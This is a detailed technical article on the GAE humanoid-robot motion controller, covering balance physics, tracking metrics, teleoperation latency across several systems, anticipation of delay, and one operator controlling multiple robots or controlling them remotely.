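Wang and colleagues vary 13 settings when training the executor, covering physical properties, motor behaviour, control delay and outside disturbances. One setting ranges from 30 to 160 per cent of its normal value, and three others from 75 to 125 per cent. The researchers call the method "curriculum" randomisation, a term for training that starts easy and gets harder.

For example, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman varied the conditions for their tracker by shifting the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres and pushing the robot every one to three seconds, which changed its sideways speed by up to half a metre per second. A policy that handles these changes has to react to what the robot is actually doing, since it can't rely on one exact model of the robot or the floor. It also can't be perfectly tuned for any one set of conditions.

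### One control step in a kick

Suppose the operator kicks with the right leg, so the right foot rises in the target. The robot weighs 35 kilograms, its feet are 20 centimetres apart, and its centre of mass is midway between them, 70 centimetres above the ground. If the robot simply lifts its right foot, it falls to the right.

A useful guide here is the capture point. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a paper on single-leg balance, describes it as the centre of mass extrapolated by its velocity. In the simple model of a weight on a stick it lies at

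*x* + *v* / √(*g*/*h*)

where *x* is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, *v* its horizontal speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height of the centre of mass. The robot can come to rest on one foot only if this point is over that foot. At a height of 70 centimetres, every 10 centimetres per second of speed moves the point by 2.7 centimetres.

To get the capture point over the left foot, the robot has to push with the right foot, which it is about to lift. In the simple model, putting all its weight on the right foot for 0.19 seconds, or about nine control steps, is enough. By then the centre of mass has moved only a quarter of the way across, but it is travelling left at 28 centimetres per second and its momentum will carry it the rest of the way. A real robot has to push for longer because it can't transfer its weight instantly.

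The operator made a similar shift before kicking, and the suit recorded the sway of their hips. GAE can use this sway as a cue, but the amount of sway suits the operator's body, and the data doesn't include forces. Some converted recordings are impossible for the robot to follow. *HuB* (2025), a system for difficult balancing poses, discards any that would put the robot's centre of mass more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the supporting foot.

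For example, in one 20-millisecond time step just after the right foot has left the ground, the capture point might be 1 centimetre too far to the left.

1. The new target puts the right foot a little higher and further forward. It says nothing about the load on the left ankle.
2. The sensors supply the joint angles and speeds and the direction of gravity. None of them measures the capture point, so the policy can respond to it only through these readings.
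3. The policy returns 29 target angles. Those for the right leg continue the kick. The one for the left ankle makes the foot press harder on its outer edge.
4. Moving the centre of pressure 2 centimetres outwards takes about 7 newton metres. With Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's ankle setting of 28.5 newton metres per radian, the ankle's target has to be 14 degrees away from its actual angle. The ankle doesn't turn that far, because the foot is flat on the floor.
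5. After 20 milliseconds the error has shrunk to about 0.92 centimetres. Without the correction it would have grown to 1.08. The next target arrives and the process starts again.

These numbers come from the simple model and another team's joint settings, not from measurements of GAE, whose network may get a similar result in a different way. But the limits apply to any controller. Once the capture point passes the edge of the foot, the ankle alone can't bring it back, and the robot has to swing its arms or torso, hop, or put the other foot down.

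In one test, Wang and colleagues froze the target during the kick, while one leg was in the air, so that the robot kept receiving the same unstable pose. The robot settled into a balanced posture close to that pose instead of holding it and toppling.

### How researchers measure tracking

Three measures are common in this field:

- Success rate is the share of test movements that the robot completes without failing. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman count a failure when the torso touches the ground. Other teams also count a robot that strays too far from its target.
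- Joint-position error is the difference between the robot's joint angles and the target angles. On a real G1, Li and colleagues measured about 4 degrees for walking and 5 for a cartwheel, 14 to 18 per cent more than in simulation.
- Keypoint error is the average distance between points on the robot's body, such as the elbows and ankles, and where they should be.

On the hardest of its three simulated test sets, GAE had a mean keypoint error of 0.045 without anticipation of delay. If the unit is metres, as is usual, that is 4.5 centimetres.

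A robot can copy a movement well by one measure and badly by another. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman retrained an existing tracker, TWIST2, on their own data, it placed key body parts 10 per cent more accurately than their policy did, but its joint-position error was 38 per cent higher. The robot's hands and feet were in the right places, but its limbs were bent differently from the motion it was copying. Their own policy kept body parts within 4.4 centimetres of their targets on average, but the robot's base was off by 20 centimetres. That drift hardly matters in a dance, but it will make the robot miss a door handle.

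Success rate is an even weaker guide to balance, because a robot that hops or briefly puts its raised foot down has not fallen and can still count as successful. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* introduced a stricter simulated test of standing on one leg. None of the eight released general trackers it tested held a single clean stance, while a policy trained specifically for the task held 89 of 90 poses. The test appeared a month before the GAE paper and almost certainly did not include GAE, so nobody has shown whether GAE would do better. Testing it would be informative because the robot's best-known demonstration is a kick.

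### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues found that more training data improved tracking and that augmentation improved it further. On all three test sets, the two-stage version, which uses the generator and executor, had a higher success rate than a policy trained directly from scratch, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the movements. They present these results in charts, and their text describes the direction of the effects but not their size.

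In the OmniTrack experiments, Li and colleagues tested the same idea on another system with far less data. They trained policies on either raw converted movements or physically corrected ones, using a collection that totals only two and a half hours, and pushed the simulated robots at random during the tests. With raw movements, success fell from 95.1 per cent on an eighth of the collection to 88.2 per cent on all of it, while with corrected movements it stayed at about 92.6 per cent. Correction therefore appears to have brought no benefit on the smallest sample, but it became useful as the data grew more varied. That would make it more important for GAE, with over 10,000 hours of data.

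Li and colleagues also tested whether the gain comes mainly from the generator's privileged information rather than from cleaner targets. They trained "teacher" policies with privileged information and had "student" policies learn from them, all on raw movements. On difficult movements, these students succeeded 67 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for the two-stage method. On easier movements from outside the training data, the scores were nearly equal, at 96.5 to 96.9 per cent. GAE's charts show the same pattern, with most of the benefit in difficult movements.

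### Movements on real robots

Wang and colleagues demonstrated rapid stepping, kicks, standing on one leg and large whole-body movements on physical robots, mostly the G1. The robots also knelt, crouched and crawled, and they used tools when fitted with dexterous hands. Titan o1 performed dynamic movements too, after additional training for its body.

The robot is less likely to topple when kneeling or crawling than when kicking because more of its body touches the ground. But its knees and hands now carry weight, and each new contact jolts it. GAE's reward does not treat the feet as the only supports, a restriction that would prevent a controller from crawling.

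At a public event, two G1 robots followed separate operators in a live fighting performance, with fast arm swings, turns and kicks. This is more convincing than a laboratory setting because nobody scripted the movements. 新智元's *全球首次！杭州具身黑马比肩Figure，全身协同自主叠衣* (2026), an October article that describes GAE's job as whole-body tracking and balance control, also lists jumping among the movements.

Wang and colleagues also struck a robot hard on the pelvis, and it staggered forward for several steps and recovered. In another trial, they attached about 5 kilograms to the robot, and it kept moving smoothly. They don't report how many attempts or falls occurred in any of these demonstrations, or any tracking errors measured on hardware, so the demonstrations show what GAE can do but not how often it succeeds.

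### Where the controller fails

In simulation, GAE completed 92.1 per cent of the hardest test movements with the longest anticipation setting. Wang and colleagues do not describe what went wrong in the movements it failed.

GAE has no cameras or other sensors for its surroundings, so it can't adapt a step to a staircase or avoid an obstacle. The operator can watch where the robot is going, but can correct it only by moving their own body. If the robot faces a 15-centimetre step and the operator is standing on a flat floor, the operator must guess how high to lift their foot.

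Soft ground is another likely weakness. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested their robot on a mattress, a surface absent from its training. It could squat and move its arms with both feet planted, but they concluded that stable walking would need dedicated training. Training GAE with varied physics may help there, though the GAE paper reports no comparable trial.

Neither the 5-kilogram trial nor accurate tracking with empty hands establishes how much GAE can carry in its hands. A weight near the torso mainly changes how the robot balances, whereas a weight in the hand also pulls the arm away from its target. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung 4 kilograms from their robot's hand, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees. After they added random forces on the hands to the training, the same weight moved it 6.6 degrees.

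### Does GAE understand movement?

In August, 智东西 described GAE as a model that understands the logic behind movements rather than simply memorising them. In a relevant experiment in the September paper, Wang and colleagues stopped sending the operator's movement and instead gave the robot its own current pose as the next target. If the controller only copied its target, the robot should stop moving, because it would already be in the target pose.

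Sometimes a walking robot continued to walk, and a dancing one drifted into a "freestyle" of cradling sways and wide arm swings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned some of the structure of natural motion, such as what usually follows a given phase of a step, but they caution that this is not planning.

The result rules out the simplest kind of copying, but not memorisation. A network that had memorised a walking cycle would also continue it, since the robot's pose and speed identify the next part of the cycle. Tests on kinds of movement missing from the training data could show whether the network has learned something more general.

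### The comparison with the cerebellum

Westlake Robotics presents GAE as a cerebellum, and MANUS repeats the comparison, which has some basis. *Clinical and cognitive assessment in Friedreich ataxia clinical trials*, a review of a disease that affects the cerebellum, describes two kinds of internal model in motor control. A forward model predicts the result of a movement, and an inverse model finds the command that will produce a desired result. GAE's policy acts as an inverse model because it turns a target into commands. The small network that predicts the robot's future state during training resembles a forward model.

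*Roles of the cerebellar vermis in predictive postural controls against external disturbances* describes how damage to the cerebellum impairs the adjustments that people make before they lift a part of the body. Without these adjustments, a person lifts a leg before their weight is in the right place. A robot that merely replayed its operator's joint angles would make much the same mistake when it kicked.

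Most researchers consider forward prediction the cerebellum's main role, according to *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning*. GAE's main role, however, is to produce joint commands, and prediction is a training aid. People with cerebellar damage can still move, though with tremor and poor coordination, whereas Titan o1 without GAE could not turn the operator's movement into joint commands.

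The cerebellum also keeps learning throughout life, updating its models by comparing what it predicted with what happened. This is why a person in heavy boots walks clumsily at first but soon adjusts. GAE is trained before the robot goes to work and does not learn during use. If an ankle motor weakens with wear, the policy can compensate only as far as its training prepared it for weak motors.

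## The delay between operator and robot

End-to-end latency is the time between an operator's movement and the robot's matching movement. The claim at launch that Titan o1 responds "in milliseconds" came without a latency figure, and Wang and colleagues don't report one for any robot that runs GAE.

GAE is too slow for the robot to react within a few milliseconds. Its policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, so a new pose from the suit waits 10 milliseconds on average for the next command, and the joints then need time to move. Measured and estimated delays for other humanoids range from about 50 milliseconds to more than 400, and the phrase used at launch could describe almost any of them.

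### A budget for 54 milliseconds

*ExtremControl* (Xiong, Fang and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since revised) contains an unusually complete breakdown of the delay in a live system. The robot is a Unitree G1, and its policy runs 50 times a second, like GAE's.

| Stage | Optical motion capture | VR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: average age of the newest pose | 4 ms | 8 ms |
| Transmission: wireless link | none | 8 ms |
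| Transmission: between computers | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Retargeting | 0.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Policy computation | 0.06 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Transmission: commands to the robot | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Joint tracking | 46 ms | 46 ms |
| Sum of the stages | 51 ms | 63 ms |
| Measured from operator to robot | 54 ms | 64 ms |

The joints' physical response takes 46 milliseconds, including an average wait of 10 milliseconds for the next policy step. That is about 85 per cent of the measured delay with motion capture and about 70 per cent with VR. The team measured joint tracking in simulation and the total delays on the real system, so it is a useful check that the separate delays add up to within 3 milliseconds of the totals.

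Sensing adds the next delay. A system that sends 120 poses a second sends one every 8.3 milliseconds, so the newest pose is about 4 milliseconds old on average when the policy reads it. The VR equipment sends only 60 poses a second and adds a wireless link, which together account for the 10-millisecond difference in delay between the two set-ups.

The robot moves about 54 milliseconds after the operator. The neural network accounts for about a thousandth of that delay, so making it faster would barely help.

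Computation may matter more in GAE. Wang and colleagues report that each policy has about 852 million parameters, which matches Wang Donglin's "hundreds of millions". GAE uses a mixture-of-experts design, which typically sends each input through only some parts of the network, so a single step may not use every parameter. The network normally has to finish each step within 20 milliseconds to keep up with 50 commands a second. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of that time it uses or what computer it runs on.

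### Why joints trail their targets

The lag follows from the usual formula for a joint's torque, in which *k*<sub>p</sub> pulls the joint towards its target angle and *k*<sub>d</sub> resists its speed. The resistance applies even when the joint is moving exactly as fast as it should. Suppose the target turns steadily at speed *v*. Ignoring load and friction, the joint settles at the same speed once the pull and the resistance cancel:

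*k*<sub>p</sub> × gap = *k*<sub>d</sub> × *v*

The gap is therefore (*k*<sub>d</sub>/*k*<sub>p</sub>) × *v*, so the joint trails its target by *k*<sub>d</sub>/*k*<sub>p</sub> seconds. With the settings in *ExtremControl*, that delay is 0.2 seconds. An elbow turning at 1 radian per second would stay 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, behind its target.

A trained policy can offset part of this delay by commanding an angle beyond the one the joint should reach, but to do that well it needs to receive the movement in advance. Xiong and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation. Policies that received 32 future steps of the target motion, covering 0.64 seconds, had a delay of about 20 milliseconds whatever the joint settings. Policies that received only the current pose, as they would from a live operator, could not remove the lag, and their delay depended heavily on the settings.

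### Fast software, slower robot

Other systems have the same gap between computing time and movement. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a system that tracks the operator with a camera and controls a humanoid called THEMIS. Processing takes 54.9 milliseconds on average, measured from the camera software to the arrival of joint commands at the robot. In recorded video, however, the robot moved about 170 milliseconds after the operator, or about 250 when it used a whole-body controller that also handles balance. The software timing therefore leaves out about 115 to 195 milliseconds of the delay.

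Cao and colleagues likewise report a delay of about 20 milliseconds for HuMiT from the headset's data stream to the policy's output, and 65 milliseconds from operator to robot. The shorter figure leaves out the headset's sensing time and the joints' response time.

Smoothing can add a long delay even when it takes almost no computation. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes filters that run in less than 0.01 milliseconds but delay some movements by more than 200 milliseconds. A faster computer would not shorten this delay, because it comes from mixing each new reading with older ones. If a filter's output moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading, and 60 readings arrive a second, the output trails a steady movement by nine readings, or 150 milliseconds.

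### How GAE acts ahead

Wang and colleagues accept that the operator's data arrives late and train the policy to act ahead of it. The anticipation horizon, *τ*, sets how many control steps ahead the policy acts. Each step is 20 milliseconds, so *τ* = 4 means 80 milliseconds.

At step *t*, the policy chooses its action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> from three inputs:

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *π*( · | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*<sub>*t*−*τ*</sub>, *τ*)

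Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the robot's own current state, and *g*<sub>*t*−*τ*</sub> is the human movement *τ* steps earlier. The reward depends on how well the robot matches the human movement at step *t*. With *τ* = 4, a policy acting at 1.00 seconds into a recording receives the human pose from 0.92 seconds but is rewarded for matching the pose at 1.00 seconds. This is possible because the whole recording is available during training, so the program can score the policy against a pose it has not yet received.

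Each simulated robot trains with a randomly chosen *τ*, so one policy learns to work with a range of delays. Engineers can later change *τ* without retraining the policy.

The network receives *τ* through its record of time. A Transformer processes its input as tokens, which are small groups of numbers, and here each token describes the human motion or the robot's state at one moment. GAE marks the time of each token with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position in the sequence. When the network compares a token at position *m* with one at position *n*, the score is

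(*R*<sub>*m*</sub>*q*) · (*R*<sub>*n*</sub>*k*) = *q* · (*R*<sub>*n*−*m*</sub>*k*)

where *q* and *k* are the lists of numbers that the network derives from the two tokens, and *R* is the rotation. Only the difference *n* − *m* affects the rotation in the score. Wang and colleagues shift the positions of all the human-motion tokens by *τ*. The spacing within the human movement stays the same, but its timing relative to the robot's state changes, and the policy learns to aim further ahead when the shift is larger.

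GAE still outputs a list of joint angles. On the robot, its forecast of the operator's pose is implicit in these commands, so an engineer has no separate forecast to compare with what the operator did.

The policy's input includes the speed of each human body part and the robot's own state over the last 100 time steps, or two seconds. In a regular walk, this information is usually enough to predict where the leg will be 80 milliseconds later.

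In use, engineers measure the whole system's delay and set *τ* to match. If *τ* is too low, the robot still trails the operator, and if it is too high, the robot should run ahead during steady movements. According to 新智元, WR1, the company's model for autonomous tasks, uses the same mechanism to offset the delay that remains after the system has buffered its planned actions. The article says this leaves no time difference between intention and execution, but gives no measurement.

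### Two robots following one operator

Wang and colleagues tested the mechanism by having two Unitree G1 robots follow the same operator at the same time, one without anticipation (*τ* = 0) and the other with 80 milliseconds of anticipation (*τ* = 4). The first robot visibly lagged, still reproducing an earlier pose when the operator had reached a new one. The second matched the operator's movements more closely throughout the sequence.

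The design is good because both robots received the same spontaneous movements, so differences in the operator's performance can't explain the result. But Wang and colleagues compared the robots by looking at matched video frames. They give no latency in milliseconds for either robot and don't say how much delay remained at *τ* = 4. Their choice of 80 milliseconds suggests that the system's delay was at least about that long. The test did not include Titan o1.

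### The cost of anticipating

In simulation, Wang and colleagues ran one trained policy with six values of *τ* on their hardest test set, which contains about 50 movements such as jumping, crawling and standing up. The errors are averages over points on the body, presumably in metres and metres per second.

| *τ* | Anticipation | Success rate | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
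| 0 | 0 ms | 93.9% | 0.045 | 0.241 |
| 1 | 20 ms | 93.7% | 0.046 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 40 ms | 94.0% | 0.048 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 60 ms | 93.8% | 0.050 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 80 ms | 92.8% | 0.053 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 100 ms | 92.1% | 0.056 | 0.326 |

At *τ* = 4, the average position error is 0.8 centimetres higher than with no anticipation. This increase is small compared with the 16 centimetres by which a robot would trail a hand moving at 2 metres per second if it simply copied the hand with a delay of 80 milliseconds. But Wang and colleagues don't report how a policy performs with the same late data and no anticipation, so how much anticipation helped in their own tests is unknown.

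An average doesn't show the moments when a forecast is wrong. If the operator's hand is moving at 2 metres per second and suddenly stops, the robot doesn't receive the change for 80 milliseconds. A policy that assumes the movement will continue sends the robot's hand up to 16 centimetres too far. If the operator instead reverses direction at the same speed, the two hands move in opposite directions and can end up 32 centimetres apart, compared with 16 centimetres without anticipation.

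These are worst cases, because people usually slow a hand before stopping it, and the policy receives that change of speed. A stop is harder to forecast when the operator is startled or bumps into something. No setting of *τ* can remove this error, because information about the stop has not yet reached the robot.

The GAE paper doesn't measure whether the robot continues a movement for too long when the operator stops or reverses. The test movements must include some stops and reversals, but Wang and colleagues average the errors over whole movements. Velocity error rises by 35 per cent between *τ* = 0 and *τ* = 5, more than position error does. This would fit a policy that sometimes continues a movement for too long, but it isn't direct evidence of one. The success rate is even less informative, because a movement counts as a failure only if a tracked point strays more than 50 centimetres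 from its target, so even the 32-centimetre error would pass.

The test in which Wang and colleagues froze the target in mid-kick comes closest to a sudden stop, but they did not report how far the robot overshot or which *τ* they used.

Anticipation also can't make the robot start sooner. If an operator standing still suddenly raises an arm to catch a ball, nothing in the earlier data indicates that the arm is about to move. The robot may catch up once the movement is under way, but its first response comes after the full delay.

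### Removing delay at the source

Two other teams tried to shorten the delay itself. Xiong and colleagues changed the joint controller by adding velocity feedforward, a term that tells it how fast the target is moving:

torque = *k*<sub>p</sub> × (target angle − actual angle) + *k*<sub>d</sub> × (*η* × target speed − actual speed)

*η* sets how much of the target's speed the controller takes into account. At *η* = 0 it is the ordinary controller, which resists all movement. At *η* = 1 it resists only the difference between the joint's speed and the target's. The steady lag becomes (1 − *η*) × *k*<sub>d</sub>/*k*<sub>p</sub>, so *η* = 0.9 cuts it from 200 milliseconds to 20. In practice the lag fell by only about 70 milliseconds, and the policy's own adjustments account for at least part of the shortfall.

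Setting *η* to 1 would seem best, but each target angle stays fixed for 20 milliseconds while the real target moves on. When the new angle arrives, the joint receives a pull from the position term as well as from the speed term, and can overshoot. To avoid this, the team derived the limit

*η* ≤ 1 − *ω*<sub>n</sub>Δ*t*/4

where *ω*<sub>n</sub> is the joint's natural frequency, a measure of how quickly it responds, and Δ*t* is the time between commands. With 10 radians per second and 0.02 seconds, the limit is 0.95. They used 0.9, and turned feedforward off at the ankles and waist, where the motors drive the joints indirectly. When they tried a faster natural frequency of 15 radians per second, the robot became unstable, and they concluded that about 50 milliseconds is the practical minimum for their hardware. Feedforward has a cost too, since tracking error grew as *η* increased.

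Cao and colleagues removed two other sources of delay. Many trackers need several future frames of the target motion, and with a live operator they have to wait for those frames. A policy that needs 10 future frames at 20-millisecond intervals therefore runs at least 200 milliseconds late. HuMiT uses only the current frame. It also replaces the retargeting solver with simple scaling, which takes less than a millisecond.

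Their best evidence comes from running SONIC, an open-source motion tracker, with 10 future frames and then with 4. Using fewer frames should save 120 milliseconds, and the measured delay fell from 245 to 145 milliseconds. Without the time spent waiting for future frames, SONIC's delay is 45 to 65 milliseconds, about the same as HuMiT's total of 65.

The case against optimisation-based retargeting is weaker. TWIST2 doesn't wait for future frames, but it solves an optimisation during operation. Its delay was 120 milliseconds, 55 more than HuMiT's. But the two systems have different policies and may have different joint settings. Chen and colleagues measured a speed for GMR that works out to about 16 milliseconds per solution, so a solver that fast would explain less than a third of the gap.

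HuMiT has a delay of only 65 milliseconds without feedforward in its joint control, although *ExtremControl* attributes the delays of more than 150 milliseconds in earlier systems to the lack of feedforward. Feedforward clearly helps with the joint settings that Xiong and colleagues chose, but other settings, or a policy that commands further beyond its target, may reduce the delay about as much.

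HuMiT loses some accuracy on difficult movements. On LAFAN1, the most dynamic of its three simulated test sets, it completed 52.5 per cent of the movements, while an otherwise identical version that received the full target description completed 62.5 per cent. On the other two sets, the two versions had almost equal success rates.

### Why the figures don't line up

*Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, from a different team at Westlake University, and reports four delays. The robot's body responded after about 0.10 seconds and its movable camera after about 0.05. Video from the robot took about 0.10 seconds to reach the operator's headset. The delay between the operator's hand moving and a robot hand moving on a display was about 0.15 seconds, which leaves out the motors of a physical hand. Only the body's delay is comparable with the figures for the other systems.

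| System | Capture | Delay from operator to robot | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremControl | Optical | 54 ms | Aligned repeated hand movements in video |
| ExtremControl | VR, wireless | 64 ms | Same |
| HuMiT | VR, wireless | 65 ms median, 83 ms mean | Matched 16 movement peaks in video at 200 frames a second |
| Teleopit | VR, wireless | About 100 ms | Marked the first visible response in video by hand |
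| MIRROR | Camera | About 170 or 250 ms | Examined frames of experiment videos |
| GAE on the G1 | Motion capture | No figure | Compared *τ* = 0 and *τ* = 4 by eye |

Teleopit's method times the robot's first visible response, which comes before the robot reaches the operator's pose, so it probably gives a lower number than the other methods would for the same robot. HuMiT's median delay is lower than its mean because some of the 16 responses were much slower than the rest. The median was 60 milliseconds for squats, 78 for punches and 85 for waves.

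Measurement error alone can't explain the largest disagreements. When Xiong and colleagues checked their video method against motion capture, two cameras gave delays of 55 and 60 milliseconds and motion capture gave 51. Yet they estimated SONIC's delay at 427 milliseconds from its published video, while Cao and colleagues measured 245 when they ran it themselves. For TWIST2, the corresponding figures are 234 and 120. Differences in equipment, settings and movements evidently matter more than how a team reads the video. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons between papers, and ExtremControl's 54 milliseconds against HuMiT's 65 isn't enough to establish that ExtremControl is faster.

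Measuring GAE this way can also be misleading when the movements are repeated. A hand moving steadily up and down is easy to predict, so with *τ* = 4 the robot could appear to have almost no delay and still react late to a sudden movement. A fair test would report the delay for both repeated and sudden movements.

Most of these measurements also concern the hands and arms. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the legs' delay depends on how the policy manages the robot's weight. In the simplified kick described earlier, the robot had to push sideways for 0.19 seconds before it could lift its foot. Titan o1's foot must therefore lag much further behind the operator than its hand does, unless the sway of the operator's hips gives the policy an early cue.

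### What delay does to the operator

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, from November 2026, measured how added delay slows operators down. In a simulator, operators moved a robot's hand to random positions and orientations as quickly as they could, with 10 trials per condition. The system already had a delay of about 33 milliseconds. With a target size of 2 centimetres, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to about 26 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds and about 62 seconds with an extra 800.

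An extra 0.2 seconds of delay slowed the operators by 13 seconds, 65 times the delay itself. Because they saw the robot's position too late, they overshot the target, waited for the picture to catch up, then corrected, often more than once. According to the team, people hardly notice a delay below about 100 milliseconds, and reducing it further brings smaller gains.

That threshold seems reasonable for a stationary target but too generous for a moving one. Xiong and colleagues delayed the data sent to their own policy and had an operator use a real G1 to attempt three tasks, 10 times at each setting.

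| Approximate total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on a bat | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

Increasing the delay from 50 to 100 milliseconds halved the balancing time but lengthened cube stacking by only 9 per cent. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react, so a robot that adds another 200 doubles the total response time. The ball keeps moving during that time, while the cubes stay still. With 10 trials, the difference between 80 and 60 per cent of balls returned is only two balls, but the decline across all four delay settings is hard to attribute to chance.

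Cao and colleagues' ball-catching trials offer weaker support. HuMiT caught 2 balls in 10, while TWIST2 and the faster version of SONIC each caught none in 10, a difference that could easily be luck. More usefully, they observed that the slower systems stayed stable in everyday tasks such as carrying a jug, but the operator had to pause and correct after each movement.

One slow part can also hold up the rest of the robot. The Maniformer team found that every 100 milliseconds of extra delay in the gripper added about 200 milliseconds to the time needed to pick up and place an object, because the arm has to wait once for the gripper to close and once for it to open. A faster arm would be of limited help to Titan o1 if its hand were slow.

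An operator in the same room sees the robot's movement at once, but one watching through a headset also has to wait for the video. With Teleopit's figures of 0.10 seconds for the body and 0.10 for the video, the operator sees the result of a movement after about 0.2 seconds. GAE's anticipation can make the robot move sooner, but it does not shorten the video delay.

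## Controlling robots at a distance and several at once

The stream of poses that drives one robot can also drive several. A computer sends a copy to each robot, which runs its own GAE controller. The controller combines the shared poses with readings from that robot's joints and tilt sensors to keep it balanced, so the operator doesn't have to. If one robot is standing on a slippery patch of floor, its controller makes the extra corrections while the others keep following the poses.

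The stream needs little bandwidth. GAE's target gives positions, velocities and rotations for the 24 joints of the SMPL body model, or about 240 numbers per pose. At four bytes each and 50 poses a second, one stream takes about 0.4 megabits per second. Sending 36 separate copies would take about 14 megabits per second, which ordinary Wi-Fi can carry. Computing is the larger demand, because every robot needs its own run of a network with 852 million parameters.

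### What one operator can and can't do with a group

When several robots copy the same operator, they all make the same movements. This suits a dance or a demonstration of exercises, but it means one robot can't sweep while another lifts a box.

Researchers who study the supervision of several robots often estimate "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can keep busy:

fan-out = 1 + (time a robot can work unattended) / (time the operator spends on it at each visit)

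A delivery robot that drives alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 5, meaning one operator can run five of them. A robot that copies a live operator can't work unattended, so its fan-out for separate tasks is 1. One operator can control several copying robots at once only when they should all do the same thing.

Systems built for cooperation therefore work differently. *CoHuB* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which humanoids work together, gives each robot its own operator, who sees through that robot's camera. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a single operator, but the robots don't copy the operator's body movements. Each of its 20 participants held one force-feedback device and steered a team of robots on a screen. They steered the team through a single robot in one condition and through the team's centre in another.

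The robots in a Hangzhou band shared their timing but not their movements. According to *机器人热舞首登杭州西子廊桥* (张, 2026), five robots played different instruments, each from its own specially written score, and a shared clock led by the piano kept them together.

### A cup five centimetres to the left

Suppose three identical robots, A, B and C, stand at three tables and copy one operator who reaches for a cup. Each cup is 8 centimetres wide and each open hand spans 10 centimetres, which leaves 1 centimetre of clearance on either side. The cups are in the same place relative to robots A and B, but C's cup is 5 centimetres further left.

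When the operator reaches for the cup's position at A and B, those two robots can grasp their cups, but C's hand arrives 5 centimetres too far right and its left side hits the middle of the cup. If the operator moves 5 centimetres left, C can grasp its cup but A and B miss. Aiming halfway leaves all three hands 2.5 centimetres off, more than the 1-centimetre clearance. A single hand position can work for all three robots only if the cups' positions differ by at most twice the clearance, or 2 centimetres here.

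All three robots are copying correctly, so better balance or a faster link wouldn't help. Someone has to move the cup or the robot, or software has to give C its own correction. The software would need to locate the cup to do that automatically, but GAE has no camera input.

Even when the cup is in the right place, a robot that has turned 6 degrees too far misses it by about 5 centimetres at a reach of 50 centimetres. Robots that start in a line can easily differ by that much after a few steps, because GAE's position reward doesn't depend on where the robot is in the room.

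Keeping several robots in unison is hard even when they aren't handling objects. On the evening when the band played, five Unitree G1 robots danced on a bridge about 2 metres wide, using motion capture recorded beforehand. 张 reports that the engineers reduced the leg movements so that every robot would shift by the same amount, and that they revised and tested the routine almost daily. Nobody can edit the steps in advance when an operator controls the robots live.

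### How many robots has anyone documented?

In the published evidence, one operator has controlled at most three robots at once. Wang and colleagues did this with a G1, a Titan o1 and a PM01 (a humanoid from the Chinese company EngineAI). Their test of anticipation used one operator and two G1s. In their public fighting performance, each of the two robots had its own operator.

The company makes the larger claims. Gasgoo's *Westlake University's First Robotics Commercialization, Secures 500 Million Yuan in Six Months* (2026) describes one capture device controlling a "swarm", and 钟 describes a "cluster" making consistent, coordinated movements.

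| Source | Robots under one operator | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, different bodies | 3 | Published images, with no tracking errors or number of attempts |
| Wang and colleagues, anticipation test | 2 | Matched video frames |
| 钟 | A group, no number | Company description and a picture |
| Gasgoo | A "swarm", no number | Company description |
| CnTechPost | "Dozens of devices" | Company statement |

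The test with three robots showed that the mechanism works, and nothing obvious in the design limits it to three. Controlling "dozens" of robots is therefore plausible for simple gestures, but nobody has documented it.

Reliability matters more as the group grows. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of falling during a routine, and the falls are independent, the chance that at least one of 36 robots falls is 1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup>, or about 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report a fall rate on hardware, so the real figure for GAE could be much lower or higher.

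The group of robots also has to make up for the slowness of teleoperation. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) had one operator control one G1, using a headset for the arms and pedals for walking. The robot carried a tool successfully in every attempt and painted a surface successfully in 80 per cent of attempts, but it took substantially longer than a person working by hand. If a robot takes four times as long as a person, an operator needs four robots working in unison to match one worker, and few workplaces are uniform enough for that.

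### From Beijing to Hangzhou

At the launch, EHangzhou described imitation "without limitations of time and space". In September, Wang and colleagues reported a test of control at a distance, with the operator in Beijing and the robot in Hangzhou, about 1,300 kilometres away. The robot waved, stepped and boxed along with the operator, then grasped a bottle and handled a cardboard box.

The researchers switched on GAE's anticipation for the test but don't report the delay, the value of *τ* or any details of the network. They also don't say how many attempts the robot needed with the bottle and the box.

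Physics sets a minimum for the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the shortest possible trip takes

1,300 / 200,000 = 0.0065 seconds

or 6.5 milliseconds each way. Real cables don't follow a straight line, and equipment along the route adds time. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a clinical trial of remote operations, includes measurements between the same two cities. The average round trip took 30.6 milliseconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 13. If both directions are equally fast, a command takes about 15 milliseconds to reach Hangzhou.

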